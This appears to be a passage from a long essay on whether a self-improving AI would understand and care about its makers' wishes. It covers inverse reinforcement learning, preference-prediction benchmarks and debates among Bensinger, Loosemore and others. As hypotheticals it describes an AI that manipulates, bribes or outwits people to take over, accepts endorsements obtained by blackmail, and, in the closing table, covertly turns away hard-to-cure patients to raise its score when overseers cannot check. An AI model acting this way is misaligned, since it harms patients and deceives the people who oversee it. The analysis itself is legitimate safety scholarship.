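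Predicting perfectly what somebody will do is different from knowing what they want. The hospital's system might predict that a tired nurse will give the wrong dose about once in every 2,000 times, but that doesn't mean the nurse wants to. To infer what the nurse wants from its predictions, the system has to decide which actions are mistakes.

### The same behaviour from opposite wants

No amount of watching can settle which actions are mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person as a combination of two things. The reward function $R$ gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes all the person's good reasoning, bad habits and blind spots. The result is the person's policy $\pi$,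 a complete list of what they would do in every situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

Armstrong and Mindermann then make the observer's task as easy as they can by assuming it already knows $\pi$ exactly. The observer can therefore predict everything the person will do, and only has to infer $R$ from $\pi$.

An observer can't work out a person's reward function from their behavior $\pi$ alone, because $\pi$ is compatible with every reward function. Any reward function leads to $\pi$ when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces $\pi$. So whatever the observer does on the person's behalf, there is some reward function by which it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst mistake could.

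For example, a woman takes a second drink at a party and says the next morning that she shouldn't have. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What she wanted at the party | What she wants in the morning | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | The drink | To say she regrets it, to please her husband | She does what she wants most |
| Anti-rational | To stop at one | To say nothing | She does what she wants least |
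| No preferences | Nothing | Nothing | She follows a fixed routine |
| Weak-willed | To stop at one | To say what she really thinks | Temptation wins at the party, and judgement wins in the morning |

If the drink has a reward of 1 and stopping has a reward of 0, a rational planner picks the larger reward, so she drinks. If we reverse the sign, the drink has a reward of −1, and a planner that always picks the smaller reward also drinks. The same is true for any person with planner $p$ and reward function $R$. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as $p$ would treat its negative, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, because the two reversals cancel out.

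Observing her further doesn't settle which explanation is right. Suppose she accepts a pill that removes her taste for alcohol. She may be rational and have wanted the pill, or anti-rational and have wanted to refuse it. But a machine trying to help her has to act on some explanation. It should pour the drink if she is rational and hide the bottle if she is weak-willed, and it has no reason to do either if she has no preferences.

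### Why simplicity does not pick out the truth

Nobody would believe the anti-rational explanation. Scientists often reject silly explanations that fit the data by preferring simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't work here. Like Legg and Hutter, they measure complexity by the length of the shortest program. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour can produce $\pi$ with one more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than $\pi$.

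2. Some absurd pairs take only a few instructions to build from $\pi$. One is a planner that always produces $\pi$, with a reward of zero for everything. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to anything else, with a planner that takes the highest reward on offer. Reversing both signs of that pair gives one more.

3. Each absurd pair is therefore about as simple as any pair can be. If $K$ is program length and $c$ is a small constant, then $K(\text{absurd pair}) \leq K(p, R) + c$ for every pair $(p, R)$ that fits.

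4. The true pair $(p, R)$ and its opposite $(-p, -R)$ differ only by two minus signs, so they are about equally complex.

This holds for ordinary programming languages, in which such operations are short. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is just 0, but they would have to know the true pair first. Taking running time into account doesn't help either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the true pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad each one is. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would need to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that ideas of what is rational vary between cultures, and that people's answers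 about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

### Why engineering is different

A machine that redesigns itself can discover its engineering mistakes. If it misjudges how much heat a chip can stand, the chip fails. Several theories may fit its results, but two theories that make the same predictions in every situation lead to the same designs, so the machine doesn't need to choose between them. But two explanations of the woman's behaviour can make the same predictions and still call for opposite kinds of help.

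Bensinger thought it was easy to set up a feedback loop in which real-world results reward a machine for being smarter, but hard to set up one that rewards it for better answers to ethical dilemmas. This difference suggests how a machine could become an excellent engineer while still being wrong about what its makers want.

But the makers also complain when the system does something they dislike. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, a complaint is just more behaviour to explain, like the woman's remark in the morning. A machine that assumes most complaints are sincere could still learn a lot from them.

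### The assumptions people already make

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative", and they don't conclude that wants are unknowable. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) places the impossibility result in one setting, where a machine learns both the reward and the model of behaviour from a single stream of data.

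In theory, a machine doesn't need to assume much. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) considers people who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one. If a machine assumes that someone behaves this way, it can typically identify their reward function by watching them in two different environments. Only a constant added to every reward remains unknown, and it doesn't affect behaviour.

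Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weaker assumptions, since people make systematic mistakes as well as random slips. Assuming that a person plans the same way on similar tasks isn't enough, because an anti-rational person could do that too. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the machine already knows what the person wants in some tasks. They tested both options on simulated agents with human-like biases, which moved around a grid looking for rewards. Learning an agent's biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but it required a neural network to do the planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the gain.

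A wrong assumption can also do damage. Shah and colleagues describe a student who underestimates how long a paper will take, works late into the night and misses the deadline. A machine that attributes the late nights to a preference for short-term pleasure might decide that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so the student can have the "joy" of writing it again.

Regret is one possible source of better assumptions. In *Normative assumptions*, a blog post, Armstrong considers treating people's expressions of regret as true. For the woman at the party, this rules out the possibility that she wanted the drink and only pretended to be sorry. In a follow-up, also called *Normative assumptions*, he points out that people sometimes regret the decision itself, not just how it turned out. Someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" comes close to describing a weak-willed planner.

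The assumption has gaps. Armstrong imagines someone who receives a sword instead of an iPhone and says they are happy with it. Even if we assume they do prefer the sword, they might be an anti-rational person who wanted to lie about it and failed. Watching whether they try to get swords would help. Simplicity then becomes useful, because if someone repeatedly seeks what they say they like, the simplest explanation is that they are rational. But people also express regret or pleasure to be polite, and a rule for when to believe them soon becomes complicated. Armstrong suggests asking people which expressions of regret they consider genuine.

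Another possible way to learn what someone wants is to look inside their brain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob and deciding to call his bet. She may want the money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confident manner that he will win. These opposite wants lead to the same call. We could tell them apart by seeing whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but we would need to know which parts of her brain represented each. A superintelligence might be able to find that out.

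Human writing is an easier source for present-day AI. Novels, advice columns and court judgments often describe people who drink against their better judgement, but it is hard to think of one about a woman who wants the opposite of everything she does. A language model that learns to predict such text will probably also learn the usual way of explaining people's behaviour.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of this. In one experiment, people ranked 47 choices that somebody else had made between groups of sweets, according to how strongly each choice showed a liking for one particular sweet. For example, choosing that sweet over two others together suggests a stronger liking than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT-4o ranked the same choices, reasoning step by step, its ranking had a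 correlation of 0.97 with people's. The correlation was 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks.

The model also overestimated how rational people are. When it predicted people's choices in 9,831 problems about gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the higher average payoff, while people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Psychologists have found that people make the same mistake about each other. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may predict better, but the results show the weakness of learning assumptions from people. A machine may come to explain behaviour just as people do and make the same mistakes.

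Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is therefore a poor reason to think a machine that has learned from human writing would not know what its creators want. It applies better to a machine that has only observed people's movements, or to questions on which people's own assumptions differ.

### How well language models infer preferences

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared two ways of telling a machine what you want. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI that would make similar choices for them, and then choose from 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices when given a person's earlier choices, and 71% when given only their written instructions. Guessing would give 50%. Just two earlier choices were as useful as the instructions.

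The difficulty was largely in writing the instructions. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write them, the instructions worked about as well as the choices. People were also bad at judging which method suited them. When asked to pick one of the two copies to act for them, they chose the more accurate one about half the time. But the test counts a prediction as right if it matches what the person later chose, even if that choice was a mistake. It therefore measures how well the model predicts people's choices, which is not quite the same as how well it knows what they want.

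*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used people's own statements instead. For four to six weeks, 42 people logged their daily lives, including meals, work, exercise and shopping. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The researchers then had 54 language models guess each answer from four options.

The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person, so knowing what people usually like gave them some advantage over random guessing. The full log raised the average to 47.2%, and a profile of the person added another 3.5 points. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2% when it also had a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same release, but newer models didn't always beat older ones. Claude Opus fell from 64.5% in version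 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8, then rose to 69.5% in version 5.5.

About half of the log entries were synthetic, because the researchers had filled gaps in the real records. Removing these entries lowered the scores of four models by 2 to 11 points when the models had only the log. The researchers also didn't compare the models with human guessers, so we can't tell whether a close friend would have done better. Some answers may not be in the logs, in which case a more intelligent model wouldn't find them there either.

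In another part of the test, ten older or smaller models judged when a person would have wanted help, and why. When people did want help, the best model gave the right reason only 39.6% of the time.

*CUPID* (2025) tests whether models can infer a user's preferences from previous conversations. It reports that no model scored above 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented preferences, and most scored under 50%. Giving the models only the relevant conversations raised their scores by 20 to 30 points. One common mistake was to name preferences that would be common sense for the request instead of those the user had shown. A model can learn from human writing what people usually want from a hospital, but that writing may contain very little about what these particular directors want.

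The models do worst when the user hasn't yet formed a preference. Saracay and colleagues tested five of them as shopping assistants for simulated customers, who started with views on only a few of a product's features and formed more when the assistant gave them suitable examples or explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right product 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start. When it had five turns of conversation to help customers discover their preferences, they chose the right product together only 27.6% of the time, and none of the five models got above 56% under this condition. The models were good at finding products but taught the customers too little about what was available.

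The hospital's directors might need similar help deciding between the transplant and the hip replacements. But a system that helps people form preferences can also push them towards the preferences that are easiest to satisfy. Armstrong and Mindermann warn of machines that show people manipulative adverts and then take the resulting purchases as proof that people really like the product.

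## The argument that the ability to improve brings understanding of people

Language models have learned a good deal from human writing about what people want. Some critics think that any machine able to improve itself far beyond the human level would have to understand people, even if it started without that help, because self-improvement and understanding people take the same ability.

### Too clever to be so stupid

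Yampolskiy (2012) named the puzzle in *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?* "Singularity" is a common word for the upheaval that might follow once machines can design better machines. The paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines will be "too dumb to possess commonsense". Yampolskiy imagines scientists ordering such a machine to make all people happy. Any human would understand that they mean things like health, loving relationships and entertainment. The machine might instead lobotomise everyone or surgically fix a permanent smile on every face. It might also kill everyone, because "all people are happy" is trivially true when there are no people.

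Yampolskiy concludes that the machine lacks common sense, but he also says that it would consider only which method is fastest or cheapest. A machine that chooses by speed or cost could still know that nobody meant lobotomies. His examples therefore don't show whether the machine is ignorant of what people want or indifferent to it.

Richard Loosemore criticized a similar example for assuming an ignorant machine in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", a 2012 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, had told a radio audience that a superintelligence programmed to make people happy might put them on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore later explained that he objected to the machine's mixture of abilities: it is supposed to outwit the whole human race, yet it sincerely believes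 it is making people happy while all of them tell it to stop. It does not understand that people get a say in their own happiness and may not want too much of it. Loosemore argued that the machine would face problems at least as subtle when people tried to unplug it, and he saw no reason to expect it to solve all of those but fail to understand happiness "like a village idiot".

Loosemore thought that anyone who believed a machine could know how to improve itself without knowing what its creators want had to explain why it would understand one and not the other. In a comment on a later essay, he wrote that he would expect an AI with such a flaw to be too stupid to have reached superintelligence.

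Loosemore denied making the simpler argument that a machine too dumb to understand an order must be too dumb to be dangerous. The AI researcher Alan Bundy comes closer to that argument in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2016). He argues that the threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb, and that these endanger individual people but not humanity.

### The argument in four premises

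Kruel filled in many of the steps between improving oneself and understanding people, as part of a longer argument that also concerns how people develop software. With Loosemore's point added, the case against an ignorant superintelligence has four premises:

1. To become superhuman, a machine has to pick out the helpful changes to itself from a vast number of useless or harmful ones.

2. Picking them out takes a general ability to work out what a loosely specified goal requires.

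3. If the machine applies the same ability to its makers' words, it will discover what they meant.

4. Building a machine that uses this ability everywhere except on its makers' words would take extra, deliberate work.

If these claims are all true, a machine that makes itself superhuman probably knows what its makers want, unless they try to keep it from knowing.

Kruel illustrated the second premise with a chair. A machine that has to make one needs to know what size it should be and what material to use, or else know how to choose from endless possibilities. If it can do neither, it will do nothing or keep searching without settling on a design, rather than make a strange chair. Kruel also observed that more intelligent software needs less precise instructions. A compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, needs exactly the right input, while Apple's voice assistant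 Siri can handle a wide range of ordinary sentences.

A superintelligence should then need very little precision in its instructions. Kruel argued that to misread its makers, it would have to suspend its ability to work out exactly what a vague statement means, and do so only when interpreting what they want. Its makers would have to build in that restriction and give the machine some other way to learn its task.

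Bensinger accepted the conclusion for a mature superintelligence, but not for the seed AI that the programmers have to write. He wrote that a mature superintelligence should understand what its makers meant even better than they did, and he doubted that anyone at MIRI had ever claimed otherwise.

### Finding improvements without understanding them

Few people would dispute the first premise, since most random changes to a working program break it. It's less clear that finding the good changes takes a general understanding of goals, because a machine can try many changes and keep the ones that raise its score. Suppose one change in 10,000 makes a program faster, and the machine can test a million changes a day. It will find about 100 good ones a day without knowing why any of them work. Natural selection produced the human brain by a similar process, without any understanding.

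This method needs a quick way to check results. Suppose instead that a change counts as good only if people prefer the new version after thinking about it, and that they can judge 100 versions a day. If one change in 10,000 is still good, the machine will find one every 100 days on average. To go faster, it would have to predict which changes people will like, which requires some understanding of people. The second premise is therefore false for improvements in speed or chess, which a machine can check by itself, but quite plausible for work that only people can judge.

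The chair example also suits Kruel's argument because "make a chair" is vague. Programmers can instead choose a definite goal, like System C's count of files marked "cured", and a machine can improve at that for a long time without having to interpret a vague request.

There may not be one general ability behind all improvement. Conscious Entities' *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on a blog about the mind, doubts that inventiveness is a single capacity. Nobody can devise a brilliant new chip without knowing how the old ones worked. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine in the ancient world, but he had no metal good enough for strong boilers. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection because both knew earlier theories of evolution, had studied the wealth of species in the tropics and had read Thomas Malthus on population. If invention depends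 this much on background knowledge, a machine that knows enough to redesign chips may know very little of what it needs to understand people.

### Good programmers and good judges of people

Even a machine with great general ability might be better at some subjects than others. Bensinger argued that rewriting software productively and working out exactly what humanity prefers are different skills, and that humans have the first without the second. He thought most people would do unintended harm if they had unlimited power, however good their intentions. A chain of self-improvement needs only a program that is good at making good programmers, and that program doesn't have to be an expert in moral psychology.

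No human programmer can work out what the makers would support after unlimited reflection, so human programmers are evidence that someone can be a good engineer without knowing what the makers want in that sense. But they understand ordinary requests very well, so they are poor examples of good engineers who can't tell what someone means. If a hospital's directors ask a programmer for a system to make the patients well, the programmer knows they don't want it to turn sick people away.

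People learn to talk to others years before they learn to program, if they ever do. A machine could learn these skills in the opposite order, and human experience provides little evidence about how that would turn out.

People and their ancestors improved their technology for a long time without knowing what had shaped them. They made stone tools for more than two million years, and later invented farming, metalworking, printing and the steam engine, all before Darwin and Wallace explained natural selection in 1858. Selection had favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, including the intelligence that people used to make these inventions, but they didn't need to know this to invent things.

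The comparison with AI is imperfect, because natural selection is not a person. It had no intentions and left no instructions, and nobody could ask it a question. An AI's makers talk to it, and they complain when it gets something wrong. The example fits best if we imagine a machine that works alone and has almost no information about the people who built it. It also has an awkward ending for anyone who thinks ignorance would last, since people did eventually find out what selection had favoured. (Few of them then made having as many descendants as possible their goal, but that concerns caring and not knowledge.)

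Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who expect AI to be brilliant at some things and poor at others, give a more general reason to doubt that one ability guarantees another. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and argue that goals and environments are so varied that any single scale of intelligence would be arbitrary. A human's high IQ score is evidence about their other abilities because such abilities tend to occur together in humans, but they may not in a machine with a very different design.

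One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is a weakness of programs that label pictures. Researchers can make a program mislabel an image by altering it in ways people can't see. Some critics concluded that these programs had never learned the concepts behind the labels. But in 2019 experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a machine that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but that this alone doesn't show it lacks intelligence in general, since humans have blind spots too, such as optical illusions.

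The unevenness of AI weakens Loosemore's argument. He inferred from one ridiculous mistake that the machine would be hopeless elsewhere, and that inference is much safer about a human than about a machine. But unevenness doesn't tell us where the blind spots will be. They could just as easily be in chemistry as in understanding people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think AI is much more likely to remain uneven than to outperform humans at virtually every intellectual task, which is partly a reason to doubt that there will be a superintelligence at all. A superintelligence would by definition have few blind spots, and a failure to understand ordinary requests would be a very large one.

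### Davis and the admirable dead

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought a superintelligence could simply read about ethics. *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis, 2014), his review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, calls understanding ethics as people now do "one of the easier problems facing AI". A machine would need this understanding anyway to follow a story, and also to manipulate people, which Bostrom expects a superintelligence to do extremely well. A machine that seemed completely amoral would be bad at winning anyone's trust. Davis sees some truth in the idea, found in *The Lord of the Rings* and *Harry Potter*, that failing to understand other people's moral standards is a strategic weakness.

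Davis proposes that the makers choose a group of admirable people who have died and tell the machine, which will have read their biographies, not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. The people have to be dead because a machine might manipulate the preferences of the living. Davis offers this only as a minimum standard, which would stop the machine from exterminating or enslaving us. He does not want the machine to look for a better morality by itself, and says he would feel safer with the morality of 2014, or even of 1700.

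In 1700, slavery was legal in much of the world and some widely admired people owned slaves, so the proposal's success would depend heavily on whom the makers chose. The dead also never considered most of what a superintelligence might be able to do. A machine can learn from a biography of Gandhi what he thought of British rule in India, but not what he would have thought of redesigning the human brain.

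Davis argued that anyone who builds a general intelligence will have to solve computer vision, and asked in effect why ethics should be any harder. Bensinger replied in MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* (6 February 2015) that the builders may not have to solve either, since they might build a blind AI and let it work out how to see. Checking whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles is fairly easy, but people disagree too much about ethics to check progress there as easily. A machine also has less reason to finish learning ethics, because getting ethics wrong need not make it any less powerful. Even if ethics turned out to be easier than vision, a machine might not need ethics to start improving itself.

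He also thought the proposal had a timing problem. Suppose the makers want the machine to do what Gandhi would have wanted. If they program this goal before the machine is intelligent, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code, and they may get the definitions wrong. If they wait until it is intelligent enough to understand the request, they will need other safeguards in the meantime, and some way to tell whether its answers are honest. Bensinger had similarly argued in 2013 that programmers can't just tell a seed AI to start understanding what they mean, because it may not yet be able to understand the instruction.

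The problem of timing now looks less serious than it did in 2015. Language models learned to discuss Gandhi's opinions without anyone defining Gandhi in code, and they did so before they were much use as AI researchers. The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine could read instructions in English before they first modified themselves. Davis was right that a machine could learn a lot about human ethics by reading. He also doubted that a machine that understood morality would be hard to make moral. Bensinger answered that someone can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

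### Does ignorance take extra work?

Kruel's claim that nobody would build a selectively ignorant machine by accident depends on how the machine is built. Loosemore and his opponents seem to have had different designs in mind. In Loosemore's design, the machine uses everything it knows to interpret its goal. If its plan for making people happy causes universal protest, it will notice the conflict. Preventing it from using that knowledge to interpret the goal would take deliberate work, as Kruel thought.

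His opponents imagined a machine with a separate part that scores outcomes, while the rest looks for ways to score highly. The scoring part stays as the programmers wrote it, and connecting it to what the machine has learned about people takes extra work. AlphaZero has this design, since nothing it discovers about chess changes what counts as a win. The 2001 version of Hibbard's proposal did too, with its fixed recogniser of happy faces.

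Today's language models resemble Loosemore's machine in that they interpret a user's request with the same network they use for everything else. Training a model to misunderstand only its makers would take some effort. But developers also train these models with scores, which can be as crude as any Yudkowsky imagined.

However, a separate scoring part would not keep the rest of the machine ignorant. A machine could score itself by the number of smiling faces and still have, in another part of its memory, an excellent account of what its makers meant by happiness. The fourth premise may well be false of such a machine, but the machine would still know what its makers meant, even though its goal didn't depend on that knowledge.

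### Machines that deal with people

In his reply to Davis, Bensinger quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who gives a version of the self-improvement argument that doesn't mention intelligence. Chalmers supposes that we could build systems that program better than we do, that those systems could build still better ones, and that various other reasoning abilities would improve along with programming. Bensinger finds this more plausible than a version that relies on a single quantity called intelligence. But he leaves open whether the other abilities would keep up, and gives psychology as an example of one that might not.

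The critics can make their case whether or not the machine's other abilities keep up with its programming. If they keep up, the machine should get better at understanding people as it gets better at programming. If they lag far behind, it may become a superb programmer without becoming a superintelligence. A machine that doesn't know what its creators want is most likely in the second case, or early in the first, before its other abilities improve.

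How much a machine needs to understand people also depends on its circumstances. MIRI notes that Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to put electrical engineering ahead of impressionist painting, since engineering helps with many more goals. Understanding people might be as little use as painting to a machine that proves theorems on its own computer, with a guaranteed supply of electricity. But a machine that needs money, permission or more computers must get them from people, by persuading them, trading with them or outwitting them. To bribe a guard, for instance, it has to know what the guard wants and fears.

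The machine that people fear most, one that could take over the world, is the least likely to be ignorant of what people want. It would have to defeat billions of people who oppose it, and if it kept misjudging what they want, it would make bad offers and tell unconvincing lies. A machine that already controlled weapons or a power grid could do enormous damage by purely technical means, and might not need to understand anyone. But someone would first have to give it that control, or it would have to get past the people guarding it.

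Manipulating people requires only limited knowledge of them, though. A con artist has to know what the victim hopes for now, but not what the victim would value after years of reflection. A machine that was good at manipulating people would likewise understand what its makers meant by their instructions and what they would object to today, but it might still have no idea what they would think after hearing all the best arguments.

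A seed AI needs even less, since to make its first improvements it only has to be about as good at AI research as a skilled engineer, which is far less than it would take to overpower humanity. A seed that works in isolation on problems it can check itself is therefore the best candidate for a machine that improves itself without understanding its makers. It is unclear how far it could get before it needed to know more about people.

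### The Goodhart Singularity

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI improving itself in isolation wouldn't get very far beyond coding and AI research. Many people expect that once AI can do AI research by itself, it will soon become superhuman at everything, perhaps without leaving the data centre. Reed thinks it would only appear to, because its test scores would keep improving but the skills behind them would fail in the outside world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

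Reed starts from the claim that AI systems get good at what they can practise. Coding is unusual because the internet is full of actual code, whereas for most other jobs it has only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares learning from these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Companies therefore build environments where their models can practise. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, one of the firms that make these environments, in which an engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model.

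Reed argues that more efficient learning wouldn't solve this, because many tasks have no suitable data to learn from. Simulations wouldn't solve it either, since an AI without access to the real task can't tell whether it is improving at it. Even coding has this problem to some extent. According to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. The Darwin Gödel Machine made its main gains on this test, so some of those gains may come from code that maintainers would reject.

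The last part of the argument is about preferences. A company finds out whether its product is good when millions of people decide whether to buy it. Reed argues that nobody, however intelligent, could simulate those decisions in advance, because the information doesn't exist until people decide. The sweater shoppers who formed preferences only after seeing some examples are a small-scale case.

If Reed is right, Kruel's argument needs changing but its conclusion mostly holds. A machine would have to get its understanding of people from people, not as a by-product of the ability to improve. Until it did, it couldn't become superhuman at most of the things people do, so it couldn't become a superintelligence, though it could still become superhuman at mathematics.

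Speed would help less than one might expect. Bensinger imagined AI scientists that think a million times faster than humans, and calculated that they could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour. He added that if a discovery required a new particle accelerator, they would still have to wait for someone to build it. In Reed's argument, people cause the same kind of delay. If a customer takes ten seconds to answer a question, a machine that fast waits the equivalent of nearly four months.

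Reed admits that part of this is a guess, and he may be underestimating how much a machine can infer from a little information. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two earlier choices were as useful as written instructions, though lotteries are much simpler than most products. Market data also record only what people chose, not whether they were glad of it. A machine could learn from sales how to keep people gambling without learning that many of them want to stop.

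Recent results fit Reed's distinction between skills that a machine can practise by itself and knowledge that it has to get from people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores for that model of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. A computer can mark both automatically, so a machine can practise tasks like these without asking anyone.

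The same model did much worse at predicting what particular people liked. It got 73.2% of the preference questions in JARVIS-Bench right, even with a vague summary of each person's survey answers. If the answers to some questions weren't in the material it had, a smarter model would still have had to ask the people.

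## Understanding what is wanted without caring about it

Bensinger argued in 2013 that a machine might ask people what they want, come to understand it exactly, and still not do it. He summed this up as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". In his example, a man asks a superintelligence to fulfil his values and ends up in a heap of ashes, because the machine understood him perfectly but was pursuing something else. The man overlooks this explanation. He reasons that a superintelligence can't be too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that it can't hate him because nobody built it to, so he concludes that the disaster is impossible.

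### The seed and the superintelligence

Bensinger's argument has five steps:

1. A superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, probably better than they did.

2. This understanding consists of true beliefs, and what the machine does with them depends on its final goal.

3. The final goal comes from the seed AI. The programmers wrote the seed when they didn't fully understand human values, and the seed didn't understand them either.

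4. The superintelligence's knowledge arrives too late to help anyone write the seed.

5. If the programmers got the goal wrong, the superintelligence will therefore know that they did, and will pursue the goal anyway.

It may seem odd that something so clever would keep a goal it knows to be a mistake. But the goal is a mistake only by the makers' standard, and the machine uses that standard only if its own goal includes it. (Whether reflection might still change the goal is a separate question.)

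Bensinger argued that programmers can't avoid the problem of Friendliness by telling the seed to become Friendly once it understands what that means, because they have to code this instruction before anything in the computer understands the word. They have to supply some test of Friendliness, and the test can be wrong. Suppose the programmers of the hospital's system tell it to adopt, once it is clever enough, whatever goal the directors endorse, and they define endorsing a goal as signing a form that describes it. The more intelligent machine will know that a signature obtained by blackmail isn't a real endorsement, but its code requires only signatures, so blackmail would still pass the test. Bensinger thought that if the programmers did find code that made a machine care about what they truly intended, they would already have solved the problem of Friendliness.

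The argument works best for a machine whose programmers write its goal before it understands anything, but developers of language models work in a different order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* says that current AIs have to grasp concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. It accepts that a system can know these concepts without acting on them, but argues that early understanding makes them more likely to shape the system's motives. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't have made them pursue it directly. Developers can train a model that already knows what honesty is, so they no longer have to define it in code. This weakens the third step, but their training still has to make the model care about honesty and not about seeming honest to whoever scores its answers.

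### People who know right from wrong

Someone can easily understand what another person wants without caring about it. A chess player knows that her opponent wants to win, and she uses this knowledge to stop him. But morality might be different. Many psychologists have thought that moral judgement depends on emotion, and that people who feel nothing when they hurt others therefore don't really understand that hurting them is wrong. If this were true of every possible mind, a machine couldn't fully understand human morality without caring about it.

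Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, tested the idea on male offenders at a Dutch forensic psychiatric centre. Fourteen counted as psychopaths on a standard checklist of traits such as callousness and lack of remorse, and 23 did not. The study also included 35 healthy men without convictions. In a separate stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose significantly in the other two groups but not in the psychopathic offenders, which fits other evidence that their emotional responses are weak.

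The men considered 21 dilemmas in which harming somebody would do some good. In seven, the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch to send a runaway trolley towards one person instead of five. In the other fourteen it was direct, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than direct harm. So did 672 Dutch adults who answered online, accepting impersonal harm 75% of the time and direct harm 37% of the time. The three groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma, or on a questionnaire about matters like keeping promises and not stealing. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but do not care.

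With only 14 psychopathic offenders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. On four of the 11 direct dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, they were more willing than the non-psychopathic offenders to do the harm, by 20 to 40%. The questions were also worded "Would you", so the men said what they would do, not what they thought was right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that these answers can differ. The men's crimes don't show which of them cared, since 35% of the non-psychopathic offenders had committed murder, compared with 29% of the psychopathic ones.

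Larger studies support the claim about knowledge fairly well. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at only 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas and 0.10 with unusual moral reasoning. The first figure means it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in people's choices. *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* tested whether 109 prisoners could tell moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. There may still be some difference in knowledge, because *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review, describes a study in which people's answers seemed to depend on both their grasp of what society accepts and their own standards.

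It is less clear that psychopaths don't care. Marshall and colleagues mention poor impulse control as another possible cause of psychopathic behaviour. If that is the cause, some psychopaths may be more like the woman who takes a second drink against her better judgement. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that psychopaths may only have learned which answers others expect. That would be shallow moral understanding, but it would be enough for a machine to predict what its makers would object to.

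Psychopathic offenders therefore make it harder to argue that moral knowledge always brings moral concern. But we can infer little from them about how often developers would produce a machine with the knowledge and not the concern, because these offenders have human brains and want many of the things other people want, and a machine need not.

### Four kinds of machine

If knowing and caring can come apart, a machine can have both, either or neither. Suppose again that the hospital's system gets its score from the share of patients with no symptoms after 30 days:

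| | Cares what the directors want | Cares only about its score |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows what they want** | Treats people who are hard to cure, and asks about questions the directors haven't settled | Turns away people who are hard to cure, but only when the directors can't find out or can't stop it |
| **Doesn't know** | Tries to help but makes mistakes, and changes its behaviour when the directors object | Turns them away openly, without expecting an uproar |

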